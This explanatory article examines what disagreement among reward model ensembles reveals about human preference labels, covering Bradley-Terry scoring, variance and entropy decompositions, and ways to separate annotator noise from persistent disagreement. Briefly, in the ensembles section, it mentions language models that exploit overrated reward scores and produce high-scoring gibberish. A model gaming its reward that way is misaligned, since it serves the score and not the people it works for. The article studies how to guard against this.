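# Epistemic and aleatoric uncertainty in human preference labels

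## Three things that a reward model ensemble's disagreement might reflect

A reward model is a neural network that takes a prompt and an answer and returns a single number, which should be higher for answers that people like better. Developers use reward models in reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), a procedure for turning a language model that only continues text into one that gives people the answers they want. People compare answers, and developers train the reward model on those comparisons, then adjust the language model so that its answers score highly.

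Developers often train several reward models for the same task and compare their scores. A wide difference is a sign of uncertainty, but its source is less obvious. The people who made the comparisons may have chosen erratically, or they may have wanted different things. The prompt may also be unlike anything in the training data.

### From comparisons to scores

Reward models are trained on comparison labels, each of which records that a person (the annotator) preferred one of two answers to the same prompt. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Liu, Shi and Sun, 2026) gives an example from PRISM, a dataset of human feedback on many language models, in which two models answered a question about who the South African president is. One answered only "Jacob Zuma". The other named Cyril Ramaphosa and added that officeholders change and that it is worth checking a recent source. The annotator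 preferred the longer answer, but the label does not show whether accuracy, length or the note of caution decided it. Developers accept labels with so little information because people find it much easier to compare two answers than to write an ideal one.

To make a reward model, developers usually take a pretrained language model, remove its output layer and attach a new one that produces a single score. The link between scores and labels is the Bradley-Terry model, an assumption from a statistics paper of 1952. It makes the chance of preferring answer A to answer B depend only on the margin, which is A's score minus B's:

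P(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + exp(−margin))

This is the logistic function. A margin of 0 gives a probability of 0.5, a margin of 1 gives 0.73, and a margin of 3 gives 0.95. *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (Christiano, Leike and colleagues, 2017) compares this to Elo ratings in chess, where the gap between two ratings estimates the chance that one player beats the other. Since only the gap matters, adding ten points to every score doesn't change the probabilities, and a score on its own has no meaning.

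Training minimises a loss, which for each label is the negative logarithm of the probability the model assigned to the annotator's choice. Suppose A scores 2 and B scores 1, so the margin is 1 and the predicted probability of A is 0.73. The loss is then 0.31 if the annotator chose A and 1.31 if the annotator chose B. Minimising the loss therefore pushes the margin up when the label is A and down when it is B.

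If the pair instead has two labels, one for each answer, a margin of 1 gives an average loss of 0.81, while a margin of 0 gives 0.69, the lowest possible. If three labels out of four favour A, the best margin is about 1.1, where the predicted probability that A is preferred is 0.75. So on a pair with plenty of labels, the predicted probability for each answer approaches the share of labels it won. The formula doesn't take into account who gave the labels, so four labels from one person who keeps changing her mind produce the same margin as four labels from four people who never change theirs, if the tally is the same.

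### Ensembles and their uses

An ensemble is a set of reward models for the same task. If its members started from the same parameters and saw the same data in the same order, they would be identical, so developers must make them differ. Christiano and colleagues trained each of three members on its own random sample of the labels, drawn with replacement. In *Uncertainty Estimation for Language Reward Models*, Gleave and Irving (2022) gave each member a final layer with its own random starting values. They also counted each label either twice or not at all, with equal probability, choosing independently for each member. *RewardUQ* (2026), a comparison of methods for estimating a reward model's uncertainty, describes ensembles that need less compute because their members share one language model and differ only in a small output network or a small set of added weights.

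Varying the pretraining itself is the expensive option. In *Helping or Herding?*, Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues (2023) pretrained five language models at each of three sizes, changing only the random seed, which set the starting parameters and the sample of pretraining text. They then fine-tuned each model five times, producing 25 reward models per task and size.

An ensemble's spread is how far its members differ on the same input, measured in scores, margins or probabilities. Researchers first used it to save labels. Christiano and colleagues were training simulated robots and Atari-playing programs from people's choices between video clips one or two seconds long. They drew ten times as many pairs of clips as they needed, had each member predict the winner, and showed annotators the pairs on which the predictions varied most. They called this "a crude approximation" to the uncertainty,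 and on some tasks it did worse than choosing pairs at random. They also assumed that one answer in ten was random, reasoning that people make mistakes at a constant rate even when one clip is clearly better. Their system therefore handled human error separately from gaps in the data.

Text takes longer to label. Gleave and Irving estimated that 100,000 comparisons, at five minutes each, would take more than four years of full-time work. They also wanted to use the ensemble's disagreement to make training more cautious. Optimising a language model tends to push it towards answers that a reward model overrates, and earlier experiments had ended in high-scoring gibberish. If disagreement identified the doubtful scores, training could avoid them. *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization* (2023) tested two ways of doing this: taking the lowest score in the ensemble, or reducing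 the average score according to the variance among members. The lowest score is safe as long as at least one member does not overrate the answer.

Both uses are still current, as the review of earlier work in *Can You Trust Your Preference Models?* (2026) shows. *AERO* (Singhal, Huang and Fayek, 2026) is a recent example of the first. The method generates twenty candidate answers to each prompt and finds the one each ensemble member scores highest. If these top choices differ widely, it requests a new label; otherwise, the ensemble supplies the label. Singhal and colleagues trace the idea to query by committee, a 1992 proposal to label the examples on which a committee of models most disagrees.

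### Aleatoric and epistemic uncertainty

All this assumes a particular interpretation of the ensemble's spread, which relies on the distinction between aleatoric and epistemic uncertainty. Aleatoric uncertainty is the part we attribute to chance in the data, and more data of the same kind would not remove it. Epistemic uncertainty comes from a lack of knowledge, which more data could remedy.

*Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty in Machine Learning* (Hüllermeier and Waegeman, 2019) explains the difference with coins. If you have tossed a coin ten thousand times and half the tosses came up heads, your probability of heads on the next toss is 0.5. If a second coin might be bent and nobody has ever tossed it, your probability is also 0.5, because you have no reason to favour either side. A hundred tosses of the second coin might move your estimate to 0.8, whereas a hundred more tosses of the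 first would leave it at about 0.5. The paper quotes the statistician Ronald Fisher, who called these "two quite different states of knowledge". A probability of 0.5 alone does not distinguish them.

An ensemble seems well suited to separating epistemic from aleatoric uncertainty. Its members should agree on a probability where labels are plentiful, even if that probability is 0.5, but they can diverge where there are no labels. Gleave and Irving therefore treat disagreement between members as epistemic uncertainty and use the ensemble's overall prediction to estimate aleatoric uncertainty. *RewardUQ* states an assumption under which this makes sense, namely that one fixed reward function sets the margin for each pair and each label is drawn at random with a probability determined by that margin. Under this assumption, only the draw is random, so any uncertainty about the scores must be epistemic.

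That is a fairly strong assumption about people. Hüllermeier and Waegeman warn that neither kind of uncertainty is absolute, because both depend on the information available to the model. In their example, two classes of data points overlap heavily on one measurement but separate cleanly when a second is added, so what looked like chance was the effect of a missing variable. For comparison labels, the annotator's identity is an obvious candidate for that variable.

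Another difficulty is that most pairs have few labels. With Gleave and Irving's coin tosses, the earlier pair with two labels, one each way, would on average leave a quarter of the members training only on the label for A, a quarter only on the label for B, and the rest on both or neither. If this pair were all the training data, half the ensemble would firmly favor either A or B, and the probabilities would be widely spread. Real networks also learn from similar pairs, so the effect is milder in practice. Still, a split among the labels can cause some of the spread, and that spread would be just as wide whether one wavering annotator gave both labels or two decided annotators gave one each. More labels would shrink it, which makes it epistemic by the definition. But they would establish only that the split is even, not whether it comes from annotators wavering or from annotators disagreeing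 with each other.

### Three comparisons with the same average

Three comparisons, each with an average preference probability of 0.5, make the possibilities concrete.

In case A, the two answers are nearly identical, such as two summaries of a news story that differ in one adjective. An annotator who picks the first on Monday may well pick the second on Thursday, and so may every other annotator. Pure within-person noise of this kind is an idealisation, but people come close to it. In *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026), ten people judged the same pairs of answers again after three days, without seeing their earlier choices. They favoured the same answer in 68.0% of 75 comparisons, and in 17 of 29 (58.6%) where their first preference had been only slight. The samples are small, but 58.6% is not far from the 50% expected by chance.

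Case B has one long answer and one short one. *Diverging Preferences* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2024) gives a real example in which two models were asked whether a gold or a silver necklace makes the better gift. One wrote 356 words of factors to consider, and the other wrote 53 words. Suppose that half of all annotators always want the long answer and the other half always want the short one, so their disagreement is persistent. Across two datasets, Zhang and colleagues found that annotators diverged on more than 30% of examples. When they sorted the diverging pairs by cause, length played a part in 38% of them in one dataset and 44% in the other. They conclude that most disagreement comes from individual taste, not error. But in one of the datasets, the labels on each pair came from four different people. That is good evidence that people differ, but weaker evidence that each would choose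 the same way next week, so case B's steady preferences are an assumption.

Case C involves a subject that the training data doesn't cover. For example, the prompt might ask for a sock pattern when no label concerned knitting. One answer produces a sock and the other cannot be knitted. People who tried both would agree at once on which is better, but the labels leave the model's scores for these answers more or less arbitrary, so the uncertainty comes from model ignorance. Five ensemble members might put the probability that the good pattern is preferred at 0.9, 0.7, 0.5, 0.3 and 0.1, which average 0.5.

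Eisenstein and colleagues observed a divergence of this kind. On familiar preference data, the accuracy of their 25 reward models had a standard deviation of less than one percentage point. When the models had to pick the best of sixteen newly generated answers, two models with different pretraining chose differently more than half the time. Some of these differences may not be errors, since the answers may have been nearly equal in quality. Members can also fail in the same way. If all five gave the sock pattern 0.5, they would not disagree at all, but the epistemic uncertainty would be just as high.

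The figure of 0.5 is thus an average over something different in each case.

| | Case A | Case B | Case C |
|---|---|---|---|
| The two answers | nearly identical | one long, one short | one sound, one useless, in an unfamiliar field |
| The same person, asked again | often switches | repeats the choice | repeats the choice |
| Different people | no lasting difference | split in half | agree |
| 0.5 is an average over | occasions | people | members of the ensemble |
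| Source | within-person noise | persistent disagreement | model ignorance |

*What Does Disagreement Mean?* (Saravanan, Salla and Kota, 2026) proves that when labels don't identify the annotator, an even split fits a population of annotators who waver and a population divided into two firm camps equally well. If the annotators had to choose, it fits a population with no preference just as well. Given enough of these labels, the reward models in an ensemble should all predict a probability near 0.5 that either response is preferred, with hardly any spread, whether the annotators waver or are divided into camps.

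*AERO* filters out a pair when its ensemble members are, on average, individually close to undecided, which for a single prediction means between about 0.29 and 0.71. Singhal and colleagues call such pairs "intrinsically ambiguous", which fairly describes case A. The filter would also discard the pair in case B, though no annotator finds it ambiguous. It would keep the pair in case C with the five scattered predictions above, but not if all five members predicted 0.5, even though a single label from a knitter would have been informative.

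It is unclear which of the three sources, if any, is uncertainty about what people value. Model ignorance is the natural candidate, since in case C there is an answer that the model lacks, but the missing knowledge may be about knitting rather than values. In case B, even perfect knowledge of every annotator's preference would not give a single answer for all of them. In case A, the flips may reflect a faint preference or no preference at all.

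## Choosing how to compute the spread

A developer has to calculate an ensemble's spread before attributing it to any of these sources. The calculation can compare the members' scores for a single answer, their margins between two answers, or the preference probabilities that follow from those margins. The choice matters because the members of the same ensemble can appear to disagree on one scale and agree on another.

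### Raw scores

Suppose an ensemble has two members, which score three answers to the same prompt as follows.

| | Answer A | Answer B | Answer C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Member 1 | 2 | 1 | 5 |
| Member 2 | 12 | 11 | 8 |

The members agree about A and B. Each scores A one point higher than B, and so predicts a 0.73 probability that people prefer A. But their scores for A differ by ten points, because member 2 adds ten points to every score. Training does not remove this constant, because Bradley-Terry predictions depend only on the difference between two scores. Eisenstein and colleagues point out that the constant can even vary from prompt to prompt, since the model only compares answers to the same prompt.

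An offset like this inflates the spread and can also mislead a developer who judges each answer by its lowest score in the ensemble. Member 2 ranks C last, which should count against C. But the lowest scores all come from member 1 (2 for A, 1 for B and 5 for C), so C wins. Without the extra ten points, member 2's scores would be 2, 1 and −2, and A would win. Eisenstein and colleagues therefore call the minimum and the median "meaningless" when members have different constants.

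To fix this, they added a small penalty to the training loss, proportional to the square of the sum of the two scores in each pair. The penalty pulls the scores to opposite sides of zero, so two scores that differ by 1 come out as roughly 0.5 and −0.5 instead of 12 and 11. *RewardUQ* uses the same penalty and calls it a crucial and often overlooked step. Because the penalty only acts on training pairs, offsets might reappear on unfamiliar prompts, where a trustworthy spread would be most useful.

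*DARC* (2026), a method for choosing among candidate answers when their quality is in doubt, adjusts the scores after training instead. For each prompt, it subtracts a reward model's average score over all the candidates and divides by the standard deviation. This removes differences in scale as well as offsets, but also discards information. With two candidates and one score for each, the adjusted scores are always 0.71 and −0.71, whether the original scores were almost equal or far apart.

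Even without offsets, a spread in scores does not reflect errors that all members share. *Evaluator Ensembles Under Reward Hacking* (2026) proves that the expected disagreement is exactly the sum of two parts, one from systematic differences between members and one from errors peculiar to each member. A shared error cancels out of both.

### Offsets in a real ensemble

Banerjee, Saha and Gopalan (2024), in *Risk-Aware Alignment Must Incorporate Reward Uncertainty*, give an idea of how large offsets can be. They partly trained one reward model on about 50,000 comparisons, then froze everything except its output layer. They added nine more output layers and trained all ten on the same labels with the same settings. Because the ten resulting "models" share every layer except the last, they are much more alike than ten separately trained networks would be.

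They then scored pairs from RewardBench, a public benchmark in which each pair has an accepted and a rejected answer. Scores ran from 1 to 20. For each pair, they calculated the variance across the ten models of the accepted answer's score and of the margin, which is the accepted answer's score minus the rejected answer's.

| Dataset | Score variance, median | Score variance, mean | Margin variance, median | Margin variance, mean |
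|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chat | 3.81 | 4.22 | 1.38 | 2.37 |
| Chat-Hard | 4.53 | 4.95 | 0.24 | 0.80 |
| Safety | 5.14 | 5.56 | 0.85 | 1.56 |
| Reasoning | 4.44 | 4.71 | 0.01 | 0.09 |

A variance of 4 is a standard deviation of 2, which is large on this scale for models with identical training. Most of that variance is gone when the spread is computed on margins instead of scores. The mean variance fell by almost half on Chat and by 98% on Reasoning, which means the models' deviations on the two answers were positively correlated. If they had been independent, their variances would have added, and the margin would have varied more than either score. Chat has the smallest spread in scores but the largest in margins, so a developer looking for the least certain kind of prompt would rank Chat last using scores and first using margins.

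Banerjee and colleagues conclude that the models disagree in their preferences as well as their scores. That is right if a preference includes its strength, but two models with margins of 1 and 3 favour the same answer despite differing by two points. The margin variances alone don't show how often two of the ten models picked different winners.

Their training method gives less weight to answers whose scores vary widely across an ensemble, and for simplicity it ignores correlations between answers. An offset creates such a correlation because it shifts the scores of all answers together. Some of what the method treats as uncertainty may therefore have no bearing on which answer is better.

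### Margins and probabilities

Offsets don't affect margins, so they don't affect probabilities, which depend only on margins. But the logistic function flattens as margins grow. Two members with margins of 0 and 1 have probabilities of 0.50 and 0.73, a gap of 0.23. If their margins are 4 and 5, still one point apart, their probabilities are 0.98 and 0.99, a gap of 0.01.

In *S-EPOA*, a method for training simulated robots from people's preferences, Mu, Luan and colleagues (2024) worked out how this affects the choice of pairs to label. They assumed that every ensemble member's scores contain random errors of the same size on every pair. The variance in probabilities then rises as the two options get closer in true quality. A developer who requests labels where the probabilities vary most will therefore tend to select near-ties, even if epistemic uncertainty is no higher for those pairs than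 for others.

People also make the most mistakes on near-ties. When Mu and colleagues showed people pairs of video clips and compared their choices with the robots' true performance, agreement dropped as the difference in performance shrank. They also simulated annotators who answered at random when two options were nearly equal. With these annotators, several existing methods that select pairs by the variance in probabilities became unstable or failed, while a rule that also favoured clearly different behaviours usually did better.

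Whether margins or probabilities are the better scale depends on the purpose. An error of one point matters more when the margin is 0.5 than when it is 5, because it can change which answer scores higher, and probabilities reflect that. But choosing the slightly worse of two nearly equal answers does little harm. A developer therefore has reason to use probabilities when predicting people's choices and to look at margins when training a language model on the scores.

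### Splitting the uncertainty in two

Besides measuring the spread, one can use probabilities to divide an ensemble's total uncertainty into an "epistemic" and an "aleatoric" part. The two common ways of doing this both start from a label that is 1 if the annotator prefers A and 0 if they prefer B. Here p is one member's probability that the label is 1, and q is the average of p over all members.

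The variance decomposition is

q(1 − q) = variance of p across members + average of p(1 − p)

The left-hand side is the label's variance under the whole ensemble. On the right, the variance of p, usually called epistemic, measures how much the members' predictions differ. The average of p(1 − p), usually called aleatoric, is the variance that remains within each member's prediction.

The entropy decomposition has the same form. Entropy measures how unpredictable an outcome is, and for a label with probability p it is

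H(p) = −p log₂ p − (1 − p) log₂(1 − p)

which is 1 bit at p = 0.5 and falls to 0 when p is 0 or 1. The split is

H(q) = [H(q) − average of H(p)] + average of H(p)

The term in brackets is the mutual information between the label and the member, which is how much you would expect to learn from the label about which member is right. It is zero if all members make the same prediction, because then no label could be evidence for one member over another.

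These formulas distinguish between two ensembles that both average 0.5. If every member predicts 0.5, the variance of p is 0 and each member's p(1 − p) is 0.25, for a total of 0.25. If half the members predict 0.1 and half predict 0.9, each is 0.4 away from the average, so the variance of p is 0.16. Each member's p(1 − p) is 0.09, and the total is again 0.25. The last row of the table covers the five scattered predictions for the sock pattern in case C.

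| Members' probabilities | Variance: epistemic + aleatoric | Entropy in bits: epistemic + aleatoric |
|---|---|---|
| All at 0.5 | 0 + 0.25 | 0 + 1 |
| Half at 0.1, half at 0.9 | 0.16 + 0.09 | 0.53 + 0.47 |
| 0.9, 0.7, 0.5, 0.3, 0.1 | 0.08 + 0.17 | 0.26 + 0.74 |

The two methods give somewhat different proportions. Half at 0.1 and half at 0.9 is 64% epistemic by variance and 53% by entropy.

Both methods classify at least two thirds of the sock pattern's uncertainty as aleatoric. But everyone who tried both patterns would prefer the same one, so the labels contain no randomness. The aleatoric term is large because several members predict values near 0.5, and the formula treats such predictions as knowledge that the outcome is random. A member that predicts 0.5 because it has never encountered knitting adds as much to the term as one that has learned from a thousand evenly split labels.

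In case B, half of all annotators always want the long answer. With enough anonymous labels, every member predicts 0.5 and the split is 0 + 0.25, the same as for the nearly identical answers in case A. *RewardUQ* states the usual Bradley-Terry assumption that the reward is fixed and only the label is random. Under this assumption, evenly divided labels can only mean that the two answers have equal rewards and that annotators choose between them by chance. Some researchers instead let the reward vary at random and train models to predict its variance. As the variance grows, the predicted probability moves towards 0.5.

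### How label noise enters the spread

As the last section showed, when a pair has few labels, disagreement among them causes some of the spread. A short derivation gives the size of this contribution.

Suppose a pair has n labels, and each favours A with probability p, independently of the others. Count a label as 1 if it favours A and 0 if it favours B. The variance of one label is p(1 − p). The share of labels that favour A is the average of n such numbers, and averaging divides the variance by n. The standard error, which is the typical distance between the observed share and the true one, is the square root of the result:

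standard error in probability = √(p(1 − p)/n)

To convert this to margins, invert the logistic function. A probability p corresponds to a margin of ln(p/(1 − p)), and the slope of this curve is 1/(p(1 − p)). A small error in the probability therefore becomes an error 1/(p(1 − p)) times as large in the margin:

standard error in margin = 1/√(np(1 − p))

Converting from probabilities to margins moves the factor p(1 − p) from the numerator of the error to the denominator, so an even split has the largest error in probabilities but the smallest in margins.

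| Labels | True share for A | Standard error in probability | Standard error in margin |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 0.5 | 0.112 | 0.447 |
| 20 | 0.95 | 0.049 | 1.03 |
| 2,000 | 0.5 | 0.011 | 0.045 |
| 2,000 | 0.95 | 0.005 | 0.103 |

With twenty labels each, the evenly split pair is more than twice as uncertain as the lopsided pair in probability, but less than half as uncertain in margin. A developer who spends the labelling budget on the most uncertain pairs would therefore choose the even pair when using probability and the lopsided pair when using margin. Both calculations are correct. The lopsided pair's share of 0.95 gives a margin of 2.94, so even an error of one point leaves little doubt about which answer people prefer, but a good deal about how strongly they prefer it.

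An ensemble can reproduce these standard errors if each member trains on its own random sample of the labels. Christiano and colleagues drew the labels with replacement, which makes the share for A vary between members with a standard deviation of about √(p(1 − p)/n), estimating p by the observed share. Gleave and Irving's method of counting each label twice or not at all has nearly the same effect. The supposedly epistemic spread therefore depends on the variance of a single label, p(1 − p), divided by n.

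Collecting a hundred times as many labels makes the spread ten times smaller on both scales, for any value of p between 0 and 1. The formulas contain only n and p, so the spread doesn't depend on why the labels are split. For example, if twenty randomly chosen people each label an evenly split pair once, the standard error is 0.112 whether individuals waver between the two answers or form two camps with firm preferences.

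The calculation changes if the same people give several labels. Suppose four people each judge an evenly split pair five times. If they waver, the twenty labels are independent and the standard error is 0.112. If they never change their minds, the repeats add no information and the standard error is 0.25, the same as for four labels. An ensemble that resamples the labels without knowing who gave them would treat all twenty as independent. If the labels happened to split evenly, its spread would be about 0.112 in both cases, less than half the correct value for people who never change their minds.

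### When real ensembles depart from the formula

The formula for margins is an approximation that works best with many labels and a share not too close to 0 or 1. With twenty labels and a true share of 0.95, all twenty will favour A 36% of the time, and the margin that best fits them is then infinite. In practice, training stops while the margin is still finite or penalises large weights, so the spread depends partly on when training stops or how strong the penalty is.

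Most pairs also have only one or two labels, and a reward model learns about a pair mainly from similar ones. A version of the formula allows for this. Instead of an ensemble, one method in *RewardUQ* uses a single output layer and calculates how precisely the training data determine its weights. In the full calculation, every training pair counts in proportion to p(1 − p). For n copies of the same pair, this adds up to np(1 − p), the quantity under the square root in the standard error for margins. But to save computation, *RewardUQ* follows earlier work and leaves out the factor p(1 − p). The estimated uncertainty then depends on how many similar comparisons the training data contain, not on how evenly people split on them.

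Many ensembles do no resampling. If their members all train to completion on the same twenty labels for a single pair, they all arrive at the same probability, and the spread is zero instead of 0.112. *Ensembles for Uncertainty Estimation* (2022) proves that ensembles without resampling can misjudge uncertainty badly when some inputs have much noisier labels than others. This is probably true of preference data, since a label on an evenly split pair has about five times the variance of a label on a pair that splits 95 to 5.

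*Epistemic Uncertainty Is Not the Reducible Kind* (Young, 2026) proves what such an ensemble's spread measures at two extremes of training. At one extreme, training leads every member to the best prediction that the data allow. The members then agree, and the spread falls to zero even if the data are far from settling the question. In Young's experiments at this extreme, the ensemble's estimate fell by three orders of magnitude while the true epistemic uncertainty did not change. At the other extreme, the members fit one fixed dataset exactly. They then differ only where the data don't constrain them, and there they keep their random starting values. The spread is proportional to the size of those values, which the developer chooses.

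Reward models presumably fall somewhere in between, but random starting weights that training barely changed would account for a good part of the spread Banerjee and colleagues found. Their ten output layers trained on the same labels, so resampling can't explain any of it. The training loss depends only on the difference between the network's representations of two answers. What the representations share barely affects the loss, so each output layer largely keeps its starting weights for that part. These weights add a large offset to both answers' raw scores, but the offset cancels when one score is subtracted from the other to get the margin.

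### Objections to the two-way split

Several researchers have argued that the trouble lies deeper, in the idea that uncertainty comes in exactly two kinds.

One complaint is that "aleatoric" and "epistemic" each have too many meanings. *Rethinking Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty* (Bickford Smith et al., 2025) lists several quantities that researchers have called aleatoric, including the randomness in the process that generates the training data, the randomness in the test data, the average entropy of the members' predictions, and the uncertainty that would remain after infinite data. These quantities can be equal in special cases, but they generally differ. For the sock pattern, for example, the average entropy of the predictions was 0.74 bits, while the randomness in people's choices was zero.

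"Epistemic" also has conflicting definitions. Kirchhof, Kasneci and Kasneci (2025), in *Position*, give the example of a model that has narrowed a probability down to two possibilities, 0 and 1. If epistemic uncertainty is the disagreement between possible models, it is at its maximum, because the two possibilities make opposite predictions. It is close to its minimum if it is the number of models still in contention, because only two remain. Another group of researchers defines it as the distance from the training data, which the example does not specify.

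A second complaint is that the two estimates are hard to separate in practice. Kirchhof and colleagues cite experiments by Mucsányi and others on a wide range of methods, in which the aleatoric and epistemic estimates had rank correlations between 0.8 and 0.999. The two estimates were also about equally good at detecting unfamiliar inputs and at predicting noise among human annotators. These experiments did not test reward models, where the two estimates need not be correlated. In the table, the ensemble with all members at 0.5 and the one with members at 0.1 and 0.9 have the same total uncertainty, so the one with more epistemic uncertainty must have less aleatoric uncertainty. But real inputs differ in their totals, so both parts can rise together.

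Bickford Smith and colleagues argue that the separation is poor because the terms of the entropy decomposition are only a model's estimates of the reducible and irreducible uncertainty, and these estimates can be far off when there is little data. In some published experiments, assuming that more data could remove all the uncertainty would have been more accurate than trusting the epistemic term.

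The most serious objection is to the definition used so far, that more data can reduce epistemic uncertainty but not aleatoric uncertainty. The definition doesn't specify what kind of data. Young gives an example with two sorts of input. All the training data are of the first sort, where the labels are fair coin tosses. On the second sort, a hidden switch completely determines the label, and the training data contain no information about the switch. Measured by mutual information, all the uncertainty about the second sort is epistemic. It stays at one bit however much training data arrives, although a single label on an input of the second sort would remove it. The uncertainty is therefore epistemic by the standard formula but not by the standard definition, and Young proves that no classification can satisfy both.

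Case C is close to this example. If the training prompts never mention knitting, another million labels on similar prompts may not reduce uncertainty about the sock pattern, while one label from a knitter could resolve it. Young also considers training data in which only a small fraction of inputs are useful, and shows that the number of labels needed is inversely proportional to that fraction. If one prompt in 100,000 is about knitting, a developer who labels random prompts can expect to collect about 100,000 labels before learning anything about knitting. Young therefore divides epistemic uncertainty into a part that more data from the same source would reduce and a part that only data from a different source would reduce.

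Aleatoric uncertainty depends on the data too, as the earlier example of a missing variable showed. *JUCAL* (2026), which presents a method for calibrating both kinds of uncertainty, accepts this point but still defends the distinction. *Sources of Uncertainty in Supervised Machine Learning* (2023) argues more generally that whether uncertainty is reducible depends on what one counts as knowledge. Kirchhof and colleagues apply this to chatbots. If a user's request is ambiguous, the uncertainty about the right answer looks irreducible given the conversation so far, but one follow-up question may remove it. They cite an older argument by Der Kiureghian and Ditlevsen that calling uncertainty aleatoric or epistemic only expresses which uncertainties a modeller intends to reduce.

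Despite these objections, the variance and entropy decompositions are correct as statements about an ensemble's predictions, and the standard errors are correct for independent labels. The spread also has some practical value. Bickford Smith and colleagues found that choosing new training examples by mutual information worked better than choosing them by total entropy, even in experiments where mutual information was the worse estimate of what infinite data would achieve. They suggest this is because mutual information tracks how much the model will learn from the next label, which matters more when only a few labels are coming. Kirchhof and colleagues also think the terms remain useful for deciding what to label, as long as people define them.

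Bickford Smith and colleagues propose defining uncertainty as the loss you expect from making the best decision you can with what you know. If the loss is the squared error of a single guess, the uncertainty is the variance. If the loss is the negative logarithm of the probability given to the outcome, as in reward model training, the uncertainty is the entropy. The choice between the two decompositions therefore follows from the choice of loss. Uncertainty is reducible to the extent that the expected loss would fall with more data, given a particular way of learning and of collecting the data.

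Suppose the decision is to predict which answer a particular person will choose. The three comparisons from the last section then look like this.

| Would these data reduce the uncertainty? | Case A: nearly identical answers | Case B: long or short answer | Case C: sock pattern |
|---|---|---|---|
| More anonymous labels on familiar prompts | No | No | No |
| Anonymous labels on knitting prompts | No | No | Yes |
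| Labels that record who gave them, including this person | No | Yes | Only if some are about knitting |

The columns differ, so the right data could in principle distinguish the three cases, as long as some labels identify the annotator.

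## Collecting labels that can tell noise from disagreement

Psychologists faced the same problem almost a century ago. In *A Law of Comparative Judgment* (1927), Thurstone wanted to measure qualities that have no physical unit, such as the excellence of handwriting, by asking people which of two specimens was better. The same observer often gives different answers on different occasions, so Thurstone supposed that the impression a specimen makes fluctuates around a typical value. These fluctuations often reverse the verdict when two specimens have similar typical values, but rarely when the values are far apart. The share of judgments favoring one specimen therefore measures how much better it is than the other. The Bradley-Terry model uses the same idea, with a slightly different curve relating the difference in values to the share of judgments.

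Thurstone applied the same equation when a single observer judges each pair many times (Case I) and when each member of a group judges each pair once (Case II). Both produce a share of judgments for each specimen, and *Rank Order as a Psychophysical Method* treats the two as interchangeable. But Case II needs an extra assumption, which Thurstone thought probably safe for lifted weights and less certain for handwriting, where it holds "if the group is not split in some curious way". Most preference datasets resemble Case II, and the annotators in case B are split in such a way, because half of them always want the long answer.

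### Three quantities behind a label

Saravanan and colleagues' model of a comparison separates these possibilities. In it, an annotator who looks at two answers prefers A (+1), prefers B (−1), or has neither preference (0). The zero covers indifference, inability to compare the answers, and refusal to choose. A person's reaction can vary from one occasion to the next, but the probability of each reaction is fixed for that person. If the interface requires a choice, an annotator with a zero reaction picks A or B with equal probability. The result is a hidden tie, a label that records a preference that doesn't exist.

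Let m be one annotator's chance of preferring A minus their chance of preferring B. It is 1 for someone who always prefers A, −1 for someone who always prefers B, and 0 for someone who wavers evenly or never has a preference. The model then has three quantities for each comparison:

- μ, the average preference, is the mean of m over all annotators.
- τ, the persistent disagreement, is the variance of m between annotators.
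- α, the hidden-tie share, is the average chance of a zero reaction.

Anonymous labels, which don't record who gave them, reveal only μ. An annotator whose chance of a zero reaction is a prefers A with probability (1 − a + m)/2. The coin adds a/2, so the annotator chooses A with probability (1 + m)/2, which doesn't depend on a. Averaged over annotators, the share of labels for A is (1 + μ)/2, whatever τ and α are.

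An even split can therefore come from any of the three populations mentioned in the first section, and distinguishing between them requires other kinds of label.

| | μ, τ, α | Anonymous labels | Same person asked twice | Labels with an abstain option |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Everyone wavers | 0, 0, 0 | half for A | half of the pairs match | half for A, half for B |
| Two firm camps | 0, 1, 0 | half for A | all pairs match | half for A, half for B |
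| Nobody has a preference | 0, 0, 1 | half for A | half of the pairs match | everyone abstains |

Saravanan and colleagues also prove that any test that uses only anonymous labels to distinguish two such populations must be wrong at least half the time for one of them.

Lopsided splits are ambiguous too. If A wins 60% of the labels, μ is 0.2, but α could be anything from 0 to 0.8. At 0.8, 20% of annotators prefer A and the other 80% don't care and choose at random. Half of those random choices go to A, which brings its share to 60%.

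The table omits model ignorance because the three quantities describe people, and the proofs assume that any number of labels is available for the comparison. The problem in Case C was that nobody had labelled a sock pattern.

### Asking the same person twice

A repeat label is a second label from the same person on the same comparison. To see what it adds, let p be one annotator's chance of choosing A when forced to choose, and q the average of p over all annotators. Two labels from different people disagree when one is for A and the other for B, which has probability 2q(1 − q). Two labels from one person disagree with probability 2p(1 − p), provided the second answer doesn't depend on the first. So

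different-person disagreement − same-person disagreement = 2[q(1 − q) − average of p(1 − p)]

The bracket is familiar. By the variance decomposition in the last section, it equals the variance of p, except that p now varies over annotators instead of members of an ensemble. Since m = 2p − 1, the variance of m is four times the variance of p, and the rule becomes

different-person disagreement − same-person disagreement = τ/2

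Suppose A wins 60% of the labels on some comparison, and people asked twice contradict themselves 20% of the time. Two different people disagree 2 × 0.6 × 0.4 = 48% of the time. τ is twice the difference between these rates, or 2 × 0.28 = 0.56. With labels coded as +1 and −1, the variance of a single label is 1 − μ² = 0.96, and 58% of it is persistent disagreement.

With many anonymous labels on this comparison, the members of a reward model ensemble would all predict a preference probability of 0.6, so the variance of 0.24 would be entirely aleatoric. Repeat labels from the same people make it possible to split that variance into 0.14 from differences between people and 0.10 from people contradicting themselves.

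### Finding the hidden ties

Self-contradiction has more than one explanation, though. Here are two populations that would both produce the numbers in the example.

In the first, every annotator has a preference but sometimes chooses the other answer by mistake. About 63% of annotators prefer A and 37% prefer B, and each chooses the answer they prefer 89% of the time.

In the second, nobody slips. Of the annotators, 40% always prefer A, 20% always prefer B, and 40% have no preference and toss a coin. The coin-tossers contradict themselves half the time and the others never do, so the overall rate of self-contradiction is again 20%.

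The hidden-tie share α is 0 in the first population and 0.4 in the second, and repeat labels cannot distinguish the two, however many are collected. Repeats do put an upper limit on α. People without a preference contradict themselves half the time, so α can be at most twice the rate of self-contradiction. Here that limit is 0.4.

An abstain option separates the two populations. In the first, nobody uses it and the labels still split 60 to 40. In the second, 40% of annotators abstain. The share of abstentions is α, and the share for A minus the share for B is μ. But abstentions don't determine τ, because a result of 40% for A, 20% for B and 40% abstaining could also come from a population in which every person reacts at random in those proportions, which would make τ zero. Measuring α, μ and τ takes both repeats and abstentions.

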